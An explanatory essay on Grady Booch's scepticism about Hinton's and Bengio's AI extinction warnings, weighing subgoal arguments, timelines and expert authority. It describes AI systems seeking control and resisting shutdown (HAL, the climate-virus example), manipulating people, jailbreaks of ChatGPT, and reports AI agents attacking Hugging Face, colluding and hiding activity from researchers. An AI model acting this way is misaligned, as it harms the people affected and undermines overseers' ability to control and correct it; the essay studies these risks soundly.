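# Grady Booch's response to Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's AI-risk warnings

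## The warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and who Grady Booch is

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research laid much of the groundwork for today's artificial intelligence. In the spring of 2023, both warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival. Grady Booch, an American software engineer and IBM Fellow, has been one of the public sceptics of such claims, mostly in short social-media posts and interviews.

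Some terms recur in the dispute. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Deep learning, which Hinton and Bengio helped to found, means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. These networks consist of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them to improve the network's outputs. A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning system trained to predict text. LLMs are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and of AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on a computer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as flexible and capable as a human across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and Booch's is more demanding than most. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

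### Spring 2023

Hinton was 75 and a vice president at Google when he announced, in early May 2023, that he was leaving the company. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that he wanted to speak more freely. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, by Brown, also gives his age and a change of mind as reasons. Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the human brain, but LLMs such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest, now seemed to him to be starting to show commonsense reasoning. He thought Google had done nothing wrong in developing AI. On 3 May he explained his fears by video to a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

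The same day, Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. He thought they differed mainly in temperament, as Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person" and he himself leaned towards optimism. Bengio had already joined a call for a six-month pause on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. But his first worry in that interview was that people would misuse AI to spread disinformation, carry out cyberattacks and destabilise democracies. On 22 May Bengio (2023) published an essay that went much further and addressed the loss of human control over AI itself.

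Then, on 30 May, both men signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists their names first, ahead of the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A preamble explained that the organisers thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and hoped a short text would open up discussion, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement contains no argument or probability, so people could sign it for different reasons. Hinton and Bengio gave theirs in the talk and the essay.

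The press release introduced Hinton and Bengio as Turing Award winners. They had shared the 2018 award, the highest in computer science, with Yann LeCun for breakthroughs in artificial neural networks. LeCun, who then worked at Meta, did not join them. The Effective Altruism Forum writer jai quotes him dismissing people who warned of severe and imminent risk as "professional scaremongers".

Others objected too. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told O'Brien that Hinton was overlooking harms AI was already doing, such as discrimination and hate speech, in favour of a more distant danger. Aidan Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the design of modern LLMs, and Hinton had invested in his company. Gomez thought the fears were "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do and hindered practical policy.

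### The argument, step by step

Readers can check the reasoning behind the warnings without trusting Hinton or Bengio. The argument depends on showing that machines could become more intelligent than people, that such machines might seek control, and that nobody knows how to make sure they don't.

Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. Anyone who rejects this, he says, must either believe in a supernatural ingredient or give up computational functionalism, the view that intelligence comes down to computations that do not depend on the material carrying them out. He also argues that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally overtake humans because of its other advantages. An AI system can copy itself onto many machines and pool what all the copies learn. It can read most of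 the internet, while a human takes in information through much narrower channels. It can also use far more power. A brain runs on about 12 watts, whereas a cluster of the kind that companies used to train leading LLMs in 2023 drew around a million.

Hinton cited the same advantages in his MIT talk. If one copy of a model learns something, the others can have it at once, whereas a physicist can pass on quantum mechanics only through long and painful teaching. He also pointed out that LLMs have far fewer connections than a brain but, by his estimate, hold a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. He suggested that a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor with a thousand patients could not.

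The copying and pooling are hardly in doubt, since companies already train large networks across many processors this way. The weak point is the earlier condition, a machine that learns as well as a human. Bengio concedes that evolution gave brains useful built-in tendencies for learning that current AI lacks. He also states his hypothesis slightly inconsistently. He first says that human-level intelligence is possible, but when he argues for the next step, he writes as though the principles behind that intelligence were already understood. In his conclusion, he restores the condition and says that somebody could build a dangerous system once the principles are known. Taken strictly, then, the argument implies no date. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio treats the date as a separate matter, on which many experts think superhuman capabilities could be a few years away but might equally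 take decades.

The warning about control rests on the idea of a subgoal, a goal that a system adopts because it helps with another goal. Suppose developers train a system to complete long tasks and reward it for success. Almost any long task goes better if the system stays switched on, has more computing power and meets no interference. A system that plans well may therefore pursue all three, even though no one asked it to and it has no survival instinct like the one animals evolved. In Hinton's words, "getting more control is a very good subgoal" because it helps with every other goal.

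Bengio gives the example of an AI told to fix climate change. It might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions did not make clear what counted as harm. He also compares AI systems with corporations. Society wants useful goods and services from a company but can only specify something like "maximise profit within the law", and companies then find loopholes, lobby to change the law, or pollute and pay the fine when that is cheaper. The comparison is helpful because it involves no exotic technology and because bigger companies find more loopholes. It is imperfect because a corporation depends on people who can refuse or report what they see, while Bengio argues that an AI system might not need such people.

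In 2023 these warnings were mostly about future systems. Bengio wrote that AI dangerous enough to escape human control did not yet exist and that LLMs had little or no agency (the capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world). He thought this could easily change, and cited Auto-GPT, a program that made an LLM pursue goals.

If people knew how to give a superintelligent system exactly the goals they intended, its subgoals would matter much less. This is the alignment problem. Neither man claimed to have a solution, and Hinton was not sure there was one. Bengio found it discouraging that users had easily talked ChatGPT out of its restrictions within months of its release. Keeping a system away from weapons and machinery might not help much. Hinton argued that systems that have learned from every novel and from Machiavelli would be good at manipulating people, and that even if they could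 not pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers".

Bengio accepts that the harm is not certain and that researchers may yet learn to align such systems. He answers that they have not learned to do so yet, and that a large difference in power between AI and humans could magnify even a slight mismatch in goals. This is a fair answer, but his argument depends heavily on how he defines his terms. He defines a "potentially rogue" AI as an autonomous one that *could* behave in catastrophically harmful ways. As he acknowledges, it follows more or less from the definitions that a misaligned superintelligence would qualify. This makes the argument hard to refute, but it also means that it cannot be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

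Bengio argued that solving alignment would not be enough, because someone could still decline to use the solution. If the recipe for a rogue AI became public, one genocidal person with the skill and the hardware could build one. Companies and armies under competitive pressure might also give their systems more autonomy than is safe, and the more autonomous designs would tend to win and spread. He proposed banning autonomy for AI more powerful than GPT-4, and thought the safest AI would have no agency. Hinton was more pessimistic about restraint. He told the MIT audience that stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while Google competed with Microsoft and the United States with China. He did see one reason to cooperate, which was that an AI takeover would be bad for everybody.

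### How they put it in 2025 and 2026

Both men have since shifted from predicting what AI agents might do to describing what they have done. In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) discussed self-preservation and deception in AI agents. He proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it and could serve as a guardrail on systems that do. He also recalled that ChatGPT had made him realise that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million in funding, to build this kind of AI. On the World Economic Forum's podcast, he likened training an AI to raising a tiger cub, which may or may not grow up friendly, and said that AI systems now have goals their makers did not put in.

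In October 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Bengio expected major risks from AI within five to ten years, perhaps sooner. Bengio added that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. He was describing how much risk a society should tolerate, not estimating the risk.

Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026 that 10% seemed a not unreasonable figure for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, but that nobody really knew how to work it out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed his remarks from Business Insider in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). The presenter had asked about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic and who put the chance above 10% within ten years. Hinton thought it would be silly to say 1%. Since no calculation supports the 10%, it is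 best read as his judgement that complacency and certainty are both unreasonable. He was more definite about timing. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years off, later 10 to 20, and now ten years or even less.

His account of the mechanism has also shifted slightly. Later that month Hinton discussed an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide, a case close to Bengio's. According to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he conceded that a really smart system would understand that nobody meant it to get rid of people. But he said of present systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them", and that a much smarter one would often take control simply because that is how things get done. This version is stronger than the 2023 one because it survives the objection that a superintelligent machine would be unlikely to misread its instructions.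 As evidence he cited an incident in July 2026, when AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, worked together and hid what they were doing from researchers. He wanted independent evaluators to test models, as in drug regulation, and told reporters after a Senate briefing that Congress might have only a year to act. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind and that far too little effort was going into preventing it.

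### Grady Booch

Booch became known for his work on software design. The IEEE Computer Society's *IBM's Grady Booch Receives the 2016 IEEE-CS Computer Pioneer Award* (2016) credits him with originating the term and the practice of object-oriented design, which organises a program as a set of "objects", each combining data with the operations that may be performed on it. A banking program might have account objects that store a balance and handle deposits. Programmers can then change the inside of one object without rewriting everything that uses it, which matters a great deal once a system is too large for one person to understand in full.

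In the 1990s Booch, Ivar Jacobson and James Rumbaugh created the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for showing the parts of a software system and how they interact. He was chief scientist of Rational Software from its founding in 1981 until IBM bought it in 2003, and IBM lists him among its new Fellows for that year. He seems to have left the company in December 2025, although *The third golden age of software engineering*, a February 2026 episode of The Pragmatic Engineer podcast, still introduces him as IBM's chief scientist for software engineering.

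Booch has worked on AI himself. In *The Soul of a New Watson*, Booch (2011) wrote about the architecture of Watson, IBM's question-answering system. By architecture he means the significant design decisions that shape what a system is and does. He later helped with IBM's strategy for Watson and its successors, and told eWeek he was chief scientist of a project concerned with robots, avatars and physical spaces. The project aimed to add eyes, ears, hands and a face to Watson's ability to reason. "Embodiment is a requirement for true intelligence", he said in a webinar summarised in Stevens Institute of Technology's *IBM Watson's Chief Scientist Shares Glimpse of the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He also acknowledged in the webinar that understanding, debugging and modifying a system that learns is "a pretty gnarly problem", a concern not far from Bengio's.

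Still, Booch's training leads him to ask different questions. Hinton's best-known work concerns backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each connection in a network contributed to an error so that training can correct it. In deep learning, people choose the network, the data and the training method, and the behaviour emerges from training. A researcher who has spent decades watching networks acquire abilities that nobody programmed has some reason to expect them to acquire more. Booch spent those decades on systems that people design part by part, where a component that works well alone may fail in combination with the rest. Stevens Institute of Technology describes him as approaching AI as a systems engineer, with the learning component as one part of a larger whole. Someone with that background will want to know what a machine needs besides a powerful network to act competently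 in the world. That is a reasonable question to ask about the warnings, and Bengio himself holds that judging catastrophic risk takes background in several fields besides AI.

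## What Booch said, and his reasons

Booch is not known to have answered Hinton or Bengio by name on existential risk in any post, interview or press report from May 2023 or later. His only known remark about Hinton is friendly and concerns research. In early 2023, before Hinton left Google, Booch complained to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, that too much money and talent was going into small improvements. He added that he was "happy to see Hinton and others thinking radically". This section therefore describes his general view of such warnings. He gave his most direct answer to them years earlier, to other people.

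### The 2017 talk

In his TED talk *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, released in 2017, Booch argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes how a superintelligent AI could threaten all of humanity. He also named two of Bostrom's supporters, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He considered them brilliant but "fundamentally wrong".

Booch began by describing an AI he was working on that would travel to Mars with a crew and take over mission control's work on board. A radio signal takes 13 minutes on average to reach Mars, too long for mission control in Houston to help in an emergency. He compared the AI to HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "but without the homicidal tendencies". He wanted a simple brain that gave the illusion of intelligence, not a sentient machine.

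Booch did not fear such a machine, because people would teach it rather than program it. An engineer teaches a system to recognise flowers by showing it thousands of flowers, and to play Go by having it play thousands of games and teaching it to tell a good game from a bad one. A legal assistant would learn a body of law and the sense of mercy and justice that the law contains. Booch concluded that people pass on some of their values whenever they train a machine, and that he would trust the result at least as much as a well-trained human.

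This is the weakest part of the talk. A few minutes earlier, Booch had said that engineers could already build systems that set goals, make plans and learn along the way. But he said only "This we must learn how to do" about systems with an ethical and moral foundation. A machine that learns from examples full of human judgement will not necessarily adopt that judgement as its own goal. A network trained on case law might predict very well what a merciful judge would write and still not aim at mercy. Hinton has since granted half of Booch's point. He expects a really smart system to understand what people meant, but not necessarily to do it.

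Booch's other main argument was that superintelligence would not by itself give a machine the power to act. "Super knowing is very different than super doing", he said. HAL could threaten its crew only because it controlled every part of the ship, and in his view a superintelligence would need the same control over the whole world. He said nobody was building machines to control the weather or the tides, or to command "capricious, chaotic humans". Such a machine would also have to compete with human economies for resources, he argued, and people could always unplug it.

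Booch's distinction between knowing and doing is sound, since a clever system with no access to machinery or networks can do less harm than one with both. But this is reassuring only if people withhold that access, and in Booch's example they do not. The 13-minute delay is a good reason to hand control to the machine, and companies and armies have similar reasons wherever waiting for a human slows them down. Hinton's point about manipulating people also applies here.

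HAL is an awkward example for Booch's point about pulling the plug. In the film, the computer turns against the astronauts after it learns that they may disconnect it, because it cannot complete the mission if it is switched off. Staying switched on is a subgoal of the kind that worries Hinton and Bengio, although an astronaut eventually disconnects HAL. Booch's summary of Bostrom leaves out subgoals. In Booch's version, an insatiable thirst for information leads machines to learn how to learn, and they eventually discover that they may have goals contrary to human needs. This version is easier to dismiss than the argument from subgoals, but Booch did say that he had no time to unpack every part of Bostrom's argument.

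He was not worried about lone attackers either. He argued that training a dangerous system would take far more resources than an individual has, and that other people would see such a large effort coming. This argument is good if the attacker has to train the system from scratch but poor if the attacker obtains a copy, because a trained network is a set of files that costs almost nothing to copy.

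Booch also compared the fear of AI to earlier fears about technology. People once worried that cars would destroy the family, that telephones would end civil conversation and that writing would ruin the memory. He granted that these fears were partly right, but thought the technologies had extended human experience in profound ways. He called worrying about superintelligence now "a dangerous distraction" from questions such as how to organise a society that needs less human labour. The historical comparison is of limited use, because the earlier technologies did not pursue goals. The point about distraction is better, because it could hold even if Bostrom were right about the eventual danger, but it depends heavily on that danger being a long way off.

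### Architecture and the date of AGI

Marcus disagreed with one of Booch's tweets and invited him to talk on the record. In their conversation, in early 2023, they agreed that LLMs were nowhere near AGI. Marcus thought AGI would quite possibly arrive before the end of the century, but Booch expected it to take "a few generations".

Booch told Marcus that the mind is computable and that people will probably build an artificial one someday, so he accepted the first step of Bengio's argument. He expected interesting progress within a decade on memory, planning, learning and several other abilities, but thought nobody knew how to combine them. "This is a problem of architecture", he said, and neither scale nor better hardware would solve it.

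Booch had studied several cognitive architectures, which are designs for a complete mind, including SOAR, ACT-R and LeCun's latest work. He had also built his own, called Self. In every case, he said, the designers thought they had found the right design decisions, but there was always much more to do. He gave the example of a common worm whose entire neural network scientists have mapped, though nobody has been able to turn the map into armies of artificial worms. The example is a good one because it separates having a complete wiring diagram from knowing how the network works.

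He also argued from history. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had thought that formal logic would produce artificial intelligence, Edward Feigenbaum had hoped that knowledge engineering would, and now colleagues expected AGI from enough data and graphics processors. Booch admitted that studying this record had made him "jaded and cynical", and something of a contrarian about predictions. He also said that it took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to humans, and he did not believe that engineers could solve the remaining software problems in a few decades. This argument is less convincing, because engineers, unlike evolution, can deliberately work toward building a mind, copying what works and dropping what doesn't.

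Marcus replied with an example of fast progress after a long delay. For years scientists had wrongly believed that genes were made of protein. Oswald Avery worked out in 1944 that the material was DNA, Watson and Crick described its structure in 1953, and by 1983 Kary Mullis had a method for copying it at will. This all took just under 40 years. Marcus then calculated that if AGI needs seven more discoveries and the field makes one every decade, they would take 70 years, which would fit within the more than 75 years left in the century.

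Neither the figure of seven discoveries nor the decade is based on evidence, but the calculation shows that someone can agree with Booch that a great deal is missing and that progress will be slow, and still expect AGI by 2100. Booch could answer that seven discoveries might produce seven parts without producing a mind, and Marcus conceded that integrating the parts was a huge unsolved problem. Booch didn't offer his own count, and said that if he had a complete answer, he would be building it.

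Part of the disagreement was about what would count as AGI. Booch avoided the term and preferred a spectrum that begins with intelligence, meaning reasoning and learning, and runs through consciousness to sentience and sapience. He said a full synthetic mind would need some mechanism for subjective experience. Marcus asked whether he was saying that AGI must wait for sentient AI, and objected that flexible and reliable competence does not depend on sentience. Booch then endorsed Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For instance, an AI that had learned to play video games should be able to apply its skills to running a shipyard crane or cooking in a kitchen it had never seen.

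Hinton's and Bengio's argument requires a system that pursues goals competently in many settings, which is almost exactly Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The system doesn't have to feel anything, so a dangerous planner could be much closer than a sentient mind, which could be generations away. Booch himself expected the next few decades to bring AIs with better common sense, some ability to form theories and even "some sense of self".

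Booch told Marcus that if he turned out to be wrong about the date, he would be delighted by the technical advance and would buy a pizza for them to share on the beach "as we watch the fall of civilization". But he would also be "frightened" at how humanity would cope with a synthetic intelligence that appeared within a single generation. He said people were ill-prepared for a superior intelligence, and their governments lacked the wisdom to settle how humans and such beings should treat each other. He wondered what rights individuals would have in the shadow of the giant corporation that built such an intelligence, whether people would keep the new minds as slaves, and how much further the technology would divide the rich from the poor.

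In 2017 Booch called the fear of subjugation by machines unfounded. By 2023 he was prepared to be afraid if AGI came soon. He therefore disputes the timing more than the danger, though the danger he sees differs somewhat from Hinton's. Hinton and Bengio mainly fear that a machine will take control, whereas Booch had in mind what people and corporations would do with such a machine, or to it. What he told Marcus still gives no reassurance to anyone who expects AGI within ten years.

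Booch had also become less sure about whose values AI should have. In the TED talk he had spoken simply of "our values". Marcus later told him it was terrifying that so much of current AI depended on the accidents of its training data, and suggested that people might be safer with an AI whose values they could instil directly. Booch agreed that it could be safer, but asked whose values it would have, and said that he and Marcus would be having a very different conversation if they were leaders in China.

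### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for the six-month pause that Bengio supported. Booch and Marcus also signed it. The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly. The letter cites several works for its claim that AI poses profound risks, including *Superintelligence*, the book Booch had rejected in his TED talk.

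We can't tell from his signature which of the letter's reasons he shared. According to the letter, current systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, which is hard to reconcile with what he had told Marcus a few weeks or months before. The letter also covers propaganda and job losses, and someone concerned only about those could have signed it. Still, Booch did support precaution. He and Bengio were calling for the same pause two months before Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement.

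Marcus, Booch's ally in the quarrel over LLMs, sided with Hinton when Hinton spoke up in May. In *AI risks, short-term and long*, Marcus recalled sending Hinton "a word of appreciation", although the two were not known for getting along. He wrote that they still disagreed about the technical details but now agreed that there was serious risk in both the short and the long term. Marcus shared most of Booch's doubts about LLMs, so those doubts alone are not a reason to dismiss the warnings.

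### Reasoning, scaling and the body

Booch set out his doubts about LLMs at more length in *Software architecture with Grady Booch*, an episode of The Pragmatic Engineer podcast from 4 December 2024. According to the transcript in Coconote's *Insights on Software Engineering Evolution*, he called the models "pretty freaking cool" but said that their architecture made them "unreliable narrators". In his view, a model trained on the contents of the internet produces coherent text only by moving through a vast and intricate space of patterns. He said that the models "do not reason" or understand, and called them "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for systems that recombine language without grasping what it means.

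Booch also thought that scaling was reaching its limit. He and Marcus had been criticising Sam Altman of OpenAI and others for claiming that AGI was close, and Booch told the programme that the industry was already seeing diminishing returns. He said that if he needed to build a nuclear power plant to run his systems, he was probably using the wrong architecture. Bengio draws nearly the opposite lesson from the difference in power use between brains and computers, since he counts a computer's ability to use far more power among its advantages. Booch is right that the difference suggests brains do something much more efficiently. But an inefficient design can still work for anyone willing to pay for the electricity, so high power use is better evidence that scaling is expensive than that it is reaching its limit.

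Booch's argument about bodies came out of his reading in neuroscience. He had spent about six years working with neuroscientists on the architecture of the brain, and he described artificial neurons as "an echo of a whisper" of organic ones. The human cortex contains tens of millions of small columns of cells, which appear to build predictive models of the world. Other structures deal with emotion and decisions, and hormones also seem to carry messages. By contrast, an LLM has a fairly simple layered design and takes in mostly text. Booch argued that human intelligence grew because people have bodies that act in the world and respond to it, and that matching human intelligence would take a much more complex architecture.

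He added that he thinks many kinds of intelligence exist, which weakens the argument as an answer to Hinton and Bengio. Humans became intelligent through their bodies, but this does not show that a machine must do the same, and a machine does not have to resemble a human mind to be dangerous. Lacking a body does matter in practice, because a system without hands depends on people and existing equipment to act in the physical world. This point repeats the distinction between knowing and doing, and it has the same weakness.

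Some of this scepticism comes from Booch's experience inside IBM, where he saw how a company can oversell an AI system. After Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, he led a study of about a year into what IBM should do with such systems, and he warned managers against hyping them. At one briefing he contradicted a vice-president in front of the chief executive. The company did not invite him to join the Watson group. Booch later led a team of up to 35 people that developed Self, which combined neural networks with explicit symbols, and tried it out with NASA on a humanoid robot. Then Watson began losing money and, by his account, IBM fired everybody but him. Booch also has an interest in the outcome of the debate, since Self is the kind of design he says the field needs.

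Booch has also criticised LeCun, the Turing laureate who later rejected the extinction warnings, for being too relaxed about his own company's model. In the same interview, Booch called LLMs "indeed dangerous" and described a quarrel with LeCun over Galactica, a language model for scientific text that Meta released in November 2022. By Booch's account, he praised the work but asked LeCun whether he realised the implications. LeCun dismissed them, Booch kept pressing, and LeCun eventually blocked him on Twitter. This is only one side of the story, and the quarrel seems to have been about the harm that fluent, unreliable text could do, not about extinction.

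### Fear-mongering, hype and bias in 2025

In 2025, Booch posted several times on Bluesky about evolution and the body. In March he wrote that evolution had shaped minds for the physical world, with all its noise and ambiguity. In June he described the embodied mind as the product of billions upon billions of failed experiments and dead ends. These posts are about sentience and don't forecast what AI will do, but they rest on the same idea he had put to Marcus two years earlier.

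Booch came closer to addressing the warnings in a Rock the JVM podcast of 29 August 2025, *Grady Booch on Software Architecture, Effective Communication, and Computing*. Its chapter list includes "AI fear-mongering: then vs. now", which takes up five minutes of a discussion of computing history. The wording is the programme's, but it suggests the kind of comparison Booch had made in 2017 with cars and telephones. A chapter on "AI overhype" and the fear of missing out is more than twice as long. The last chapter, "Clear and present dangers: bias automation", comes in the final minute or so. Bias is automated when, for example, a company trains a hiring system on its past decisions and the system repeats the old prejudices for every applicant. This can happen without superintelligence, and it is close to the harms that Margaret Mitchell accused Hinton of overlooking.

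On 13 November Booch posted one line: "Any sufficiently advanced AI hype is indistinguishable from grift." He was adapting Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, and he named nobody. The line could apply to extinction warnings from a company that sells AI, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. It fits Hinton and Bengio much less well, since Hinton had resigned from Google and Bengio was by then running a non-profit.

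## Does eminence in deep learning give authority on existential risk?

After Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, the technology critic Paris Marx (2024), in *Geoffrey Hinton’s misguided views on AI*, agreed that he deserved recognition for his research. But Marx denied that excelling at AI models made Hinton the person to ask about their consequences for society. The objection can be set out like this:

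1. Expertise is specific to a field, so excelling in one field gives a person no special authority in another.
2. Hinton and Bengio excelled at making neural networks learn.
3. Forecasting what future machines will do to society is a different field.
4. Their fame should therefore add little to anyone's confidence in the warning.

Booch is not known to have made this objection. When he disagreed with Musk and Hawking in 2017, he argued about machines and did not challenge either man's credentials. Bengio concedes part of the objection in his FAQ, where he wrote that he had taken an interest in the risks for about a decade but was "not an ethics expert".

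The warning involves more than one field, which is a problem for the objection. How fast networks are gaining abilities, and whether anyone can reliably give them the intended goals, are questions about machine learning. Whether companies will hand over control and whether governments will stop them are questions about economics and politics, where Hinton has no special authority. A reader can reasonably take his word that the control problem is unsolved and still treat his 10% estimate as a guess.

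In *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, Romero (2023) thought that most journalists had misread Hinton, who was worried because he did not know what would happen. This makes Hinton's authority more relevant in one way, because a leading researcher is well placed to report what his field doesn't know. If somebody had found a reliable way to control a superintelligent system, Hinton would probably have heard. But although this ignorance is a reason for caution, it can't be used to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe.

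Marx also thinks Hinton has made the same mistake with ChatGPT that people made with ELIZA, a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum found that people wanted to believe ELIZA understood them. Marx thinks ChatGPT appears intelligent only because its makers designed it to mimic human language. This is a claim about neural networks, so Marx's argument depends on Hinton being wrong inside his own field as well as outside it.

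Even if the objection succeeds, it only removes a reason to believe the warning. Suppose someone starts with a 1% chance of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 99, and judges that Hinton would be three times as likely to give his warning if the danger were real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 99, or about 3%. If Marx then persuades this person that Hinton's opinion carries no information, the estimate goes back to 1%. It does not fall to zero, and the argument from subgoals is as good or bad as it was before. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

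### The case for deference

Deference means adjusting one's belief toward an expert's because the expert holds it, without assessing the expert's reasons. Most people have to defer to experts about neural networks. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay, examines how far they should defer. Its author had a friend who dismissed worries about AI until he heard Hinton in May 2023, and wondered whether the friend was right to change his mind so sharply.

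*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* credits Hinton, Bengio and LeCun with 30 to 40 years of work each. That experience alone ranks them with other deep-learning experts and below the people who build the latest systems. The three had produced only one major paper in the previous five years, on SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images. A better reason to listen to them is their record of choosing neural networks when most AI researchers preferred symbolic reasoning, and persisting through a barren period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s.

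The essay then qualifies this credit by suggesting that the pioneers were partly lucky. They liked neural networks because they resembled the brain, but the networks probably work for a different reason, their ability to represent data in a great many dimensions. One reader replied that the pioneers copied the brain because it was capable, and got capable networks, so their success was hardly just luck. That seems right, but choosing a method that will work is a different skill from predicting what people will do with it. The pioneers also failed, like nearly everyone else, to foresee how fast AI would advance in the years before 2023.

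The essay concludes that the pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources on AI risk, but that any single expert deserves less weight on this question than on most others. Nobody can forecast superintelligence the way physicists could calculate the power of an atomic bomb. So the friend had changed their view too much, though understandably, since in other fields someone of Hinton's standing would know much more about the question.

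Another reason to defer is that both men changed their minds against their own interest. A commenter on the essay recalls a 2023 interview in which Hinton traced his concern to his work on the forward-forward algorithm, a more brain-like alternative to backpropagation. He had come to think that backpropagation would beat any method inspired by the brain. If the commenter is right, Hinton changed his mind because of a result in his own field. Bengio wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain his concern.

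But this is better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right. Hinton had little career left to lose when he left Google. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested to Marx that people like Hinton would rather fight an "imaginary sci-fi villain" than look at their own part in present harms.

It is also hard to name a better-qualified group. The obvious candidates are people who study AI risk for a living, such as Paul Christiano. He long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe, but according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. But many people enter this field because they are already worried. Before a 2026 summit of leading figures in AI safety, the organisers asked attendees for the chance of human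 extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the median answer was 25%. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained of an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people partly because they agree, give them advocacy to read and then poll them. Hinton and Bengio are less open to this complaint because they were famous for other work before they began to worry.

### Three laureates who disagree

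LeCun, a fellow Turing laureate, thinks Hinton and Bengio are wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of catastrophe as 20% for Bengio, 10–20% for Hinton and less than 0.01% for LeCun. People define catastrophe differently in such estimates, and some count permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. But different definitions are unlikely to explain why Hinton's lowest figure is more than a thousand times LeCun's.

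The quarrel became public in the autumn of 2023. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, accused big technology companies of lying about some of the risks to bring about strict regulation that would shut out competitors. In milder posts reported by VentureBeat, LeCun accepted that some technology leaders were sincerely worried, but thought they exaggerated and wrongly expected superhuman AI to arrive soon and to resemble current LLMs. His employer, Meta, was releasing its models openly and stood to lose from restrictions on doing so.

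Hinton replied to LeCun that year that LeCun was discounting the opinions of experts as well qualified as LeCun himself. Marcus, in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, saw some merit in this, because LeCun did not strike him as a great listener. But he also thought that Hinton had only an intuition that LLMs understand anything, and that LeCun had only a hope that everything would turn out well.

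The retort is a good argument against near-certainty. If people who know as much as LeCun put the chance at 10% or 20%, he needs a strong reason to think they have all misjudged it so badly. The same argument applies to any lone dissenter, but the dissenter doesn't have to give in. Hinton spent years backing neural networks against equally qualified colleagues, and he was right. Hinton also has to count LeCun among the experts whose opinions he weighs.

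Averaging the three opinions doesn't settle the matter either, because two reasonable methods give results that differ by a factor of eight. Taking 15% for Hinton and 0.01% for LeCun, the ordinary average is about 12%, while the geometric mean (the cube root of the three figures multiplied together) is about 1.4%. Both results are more than a hundred times LeCun's figure, so someone who defers equally to all three laureates will not end up agreeing with him.

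A reader of Marcus's post compared expert opinion on AI with expert opinion on nuclear weapons. He supposed that a thousand physicists in 1950 would all have called the bomb an existential threat, whereas ten AI luminaries today would give at least four different opinions. He was guessing about the physicists, but they had seen the bomb work, and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

The authority objection also applies to Booch. In *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, Marcus calls him "one of the deepest minds on software development in the history of the field", but that praise is for work in a different field. Booch's career is relevant to how complicated systems fail, and so to the risks of giving an AI control of anything important, but it gives him no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive. His "few generations" and Hinton's ten years are both forecasts about future machines,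 so anyone who sets aside Hinton's fame should set aside Booch's too.

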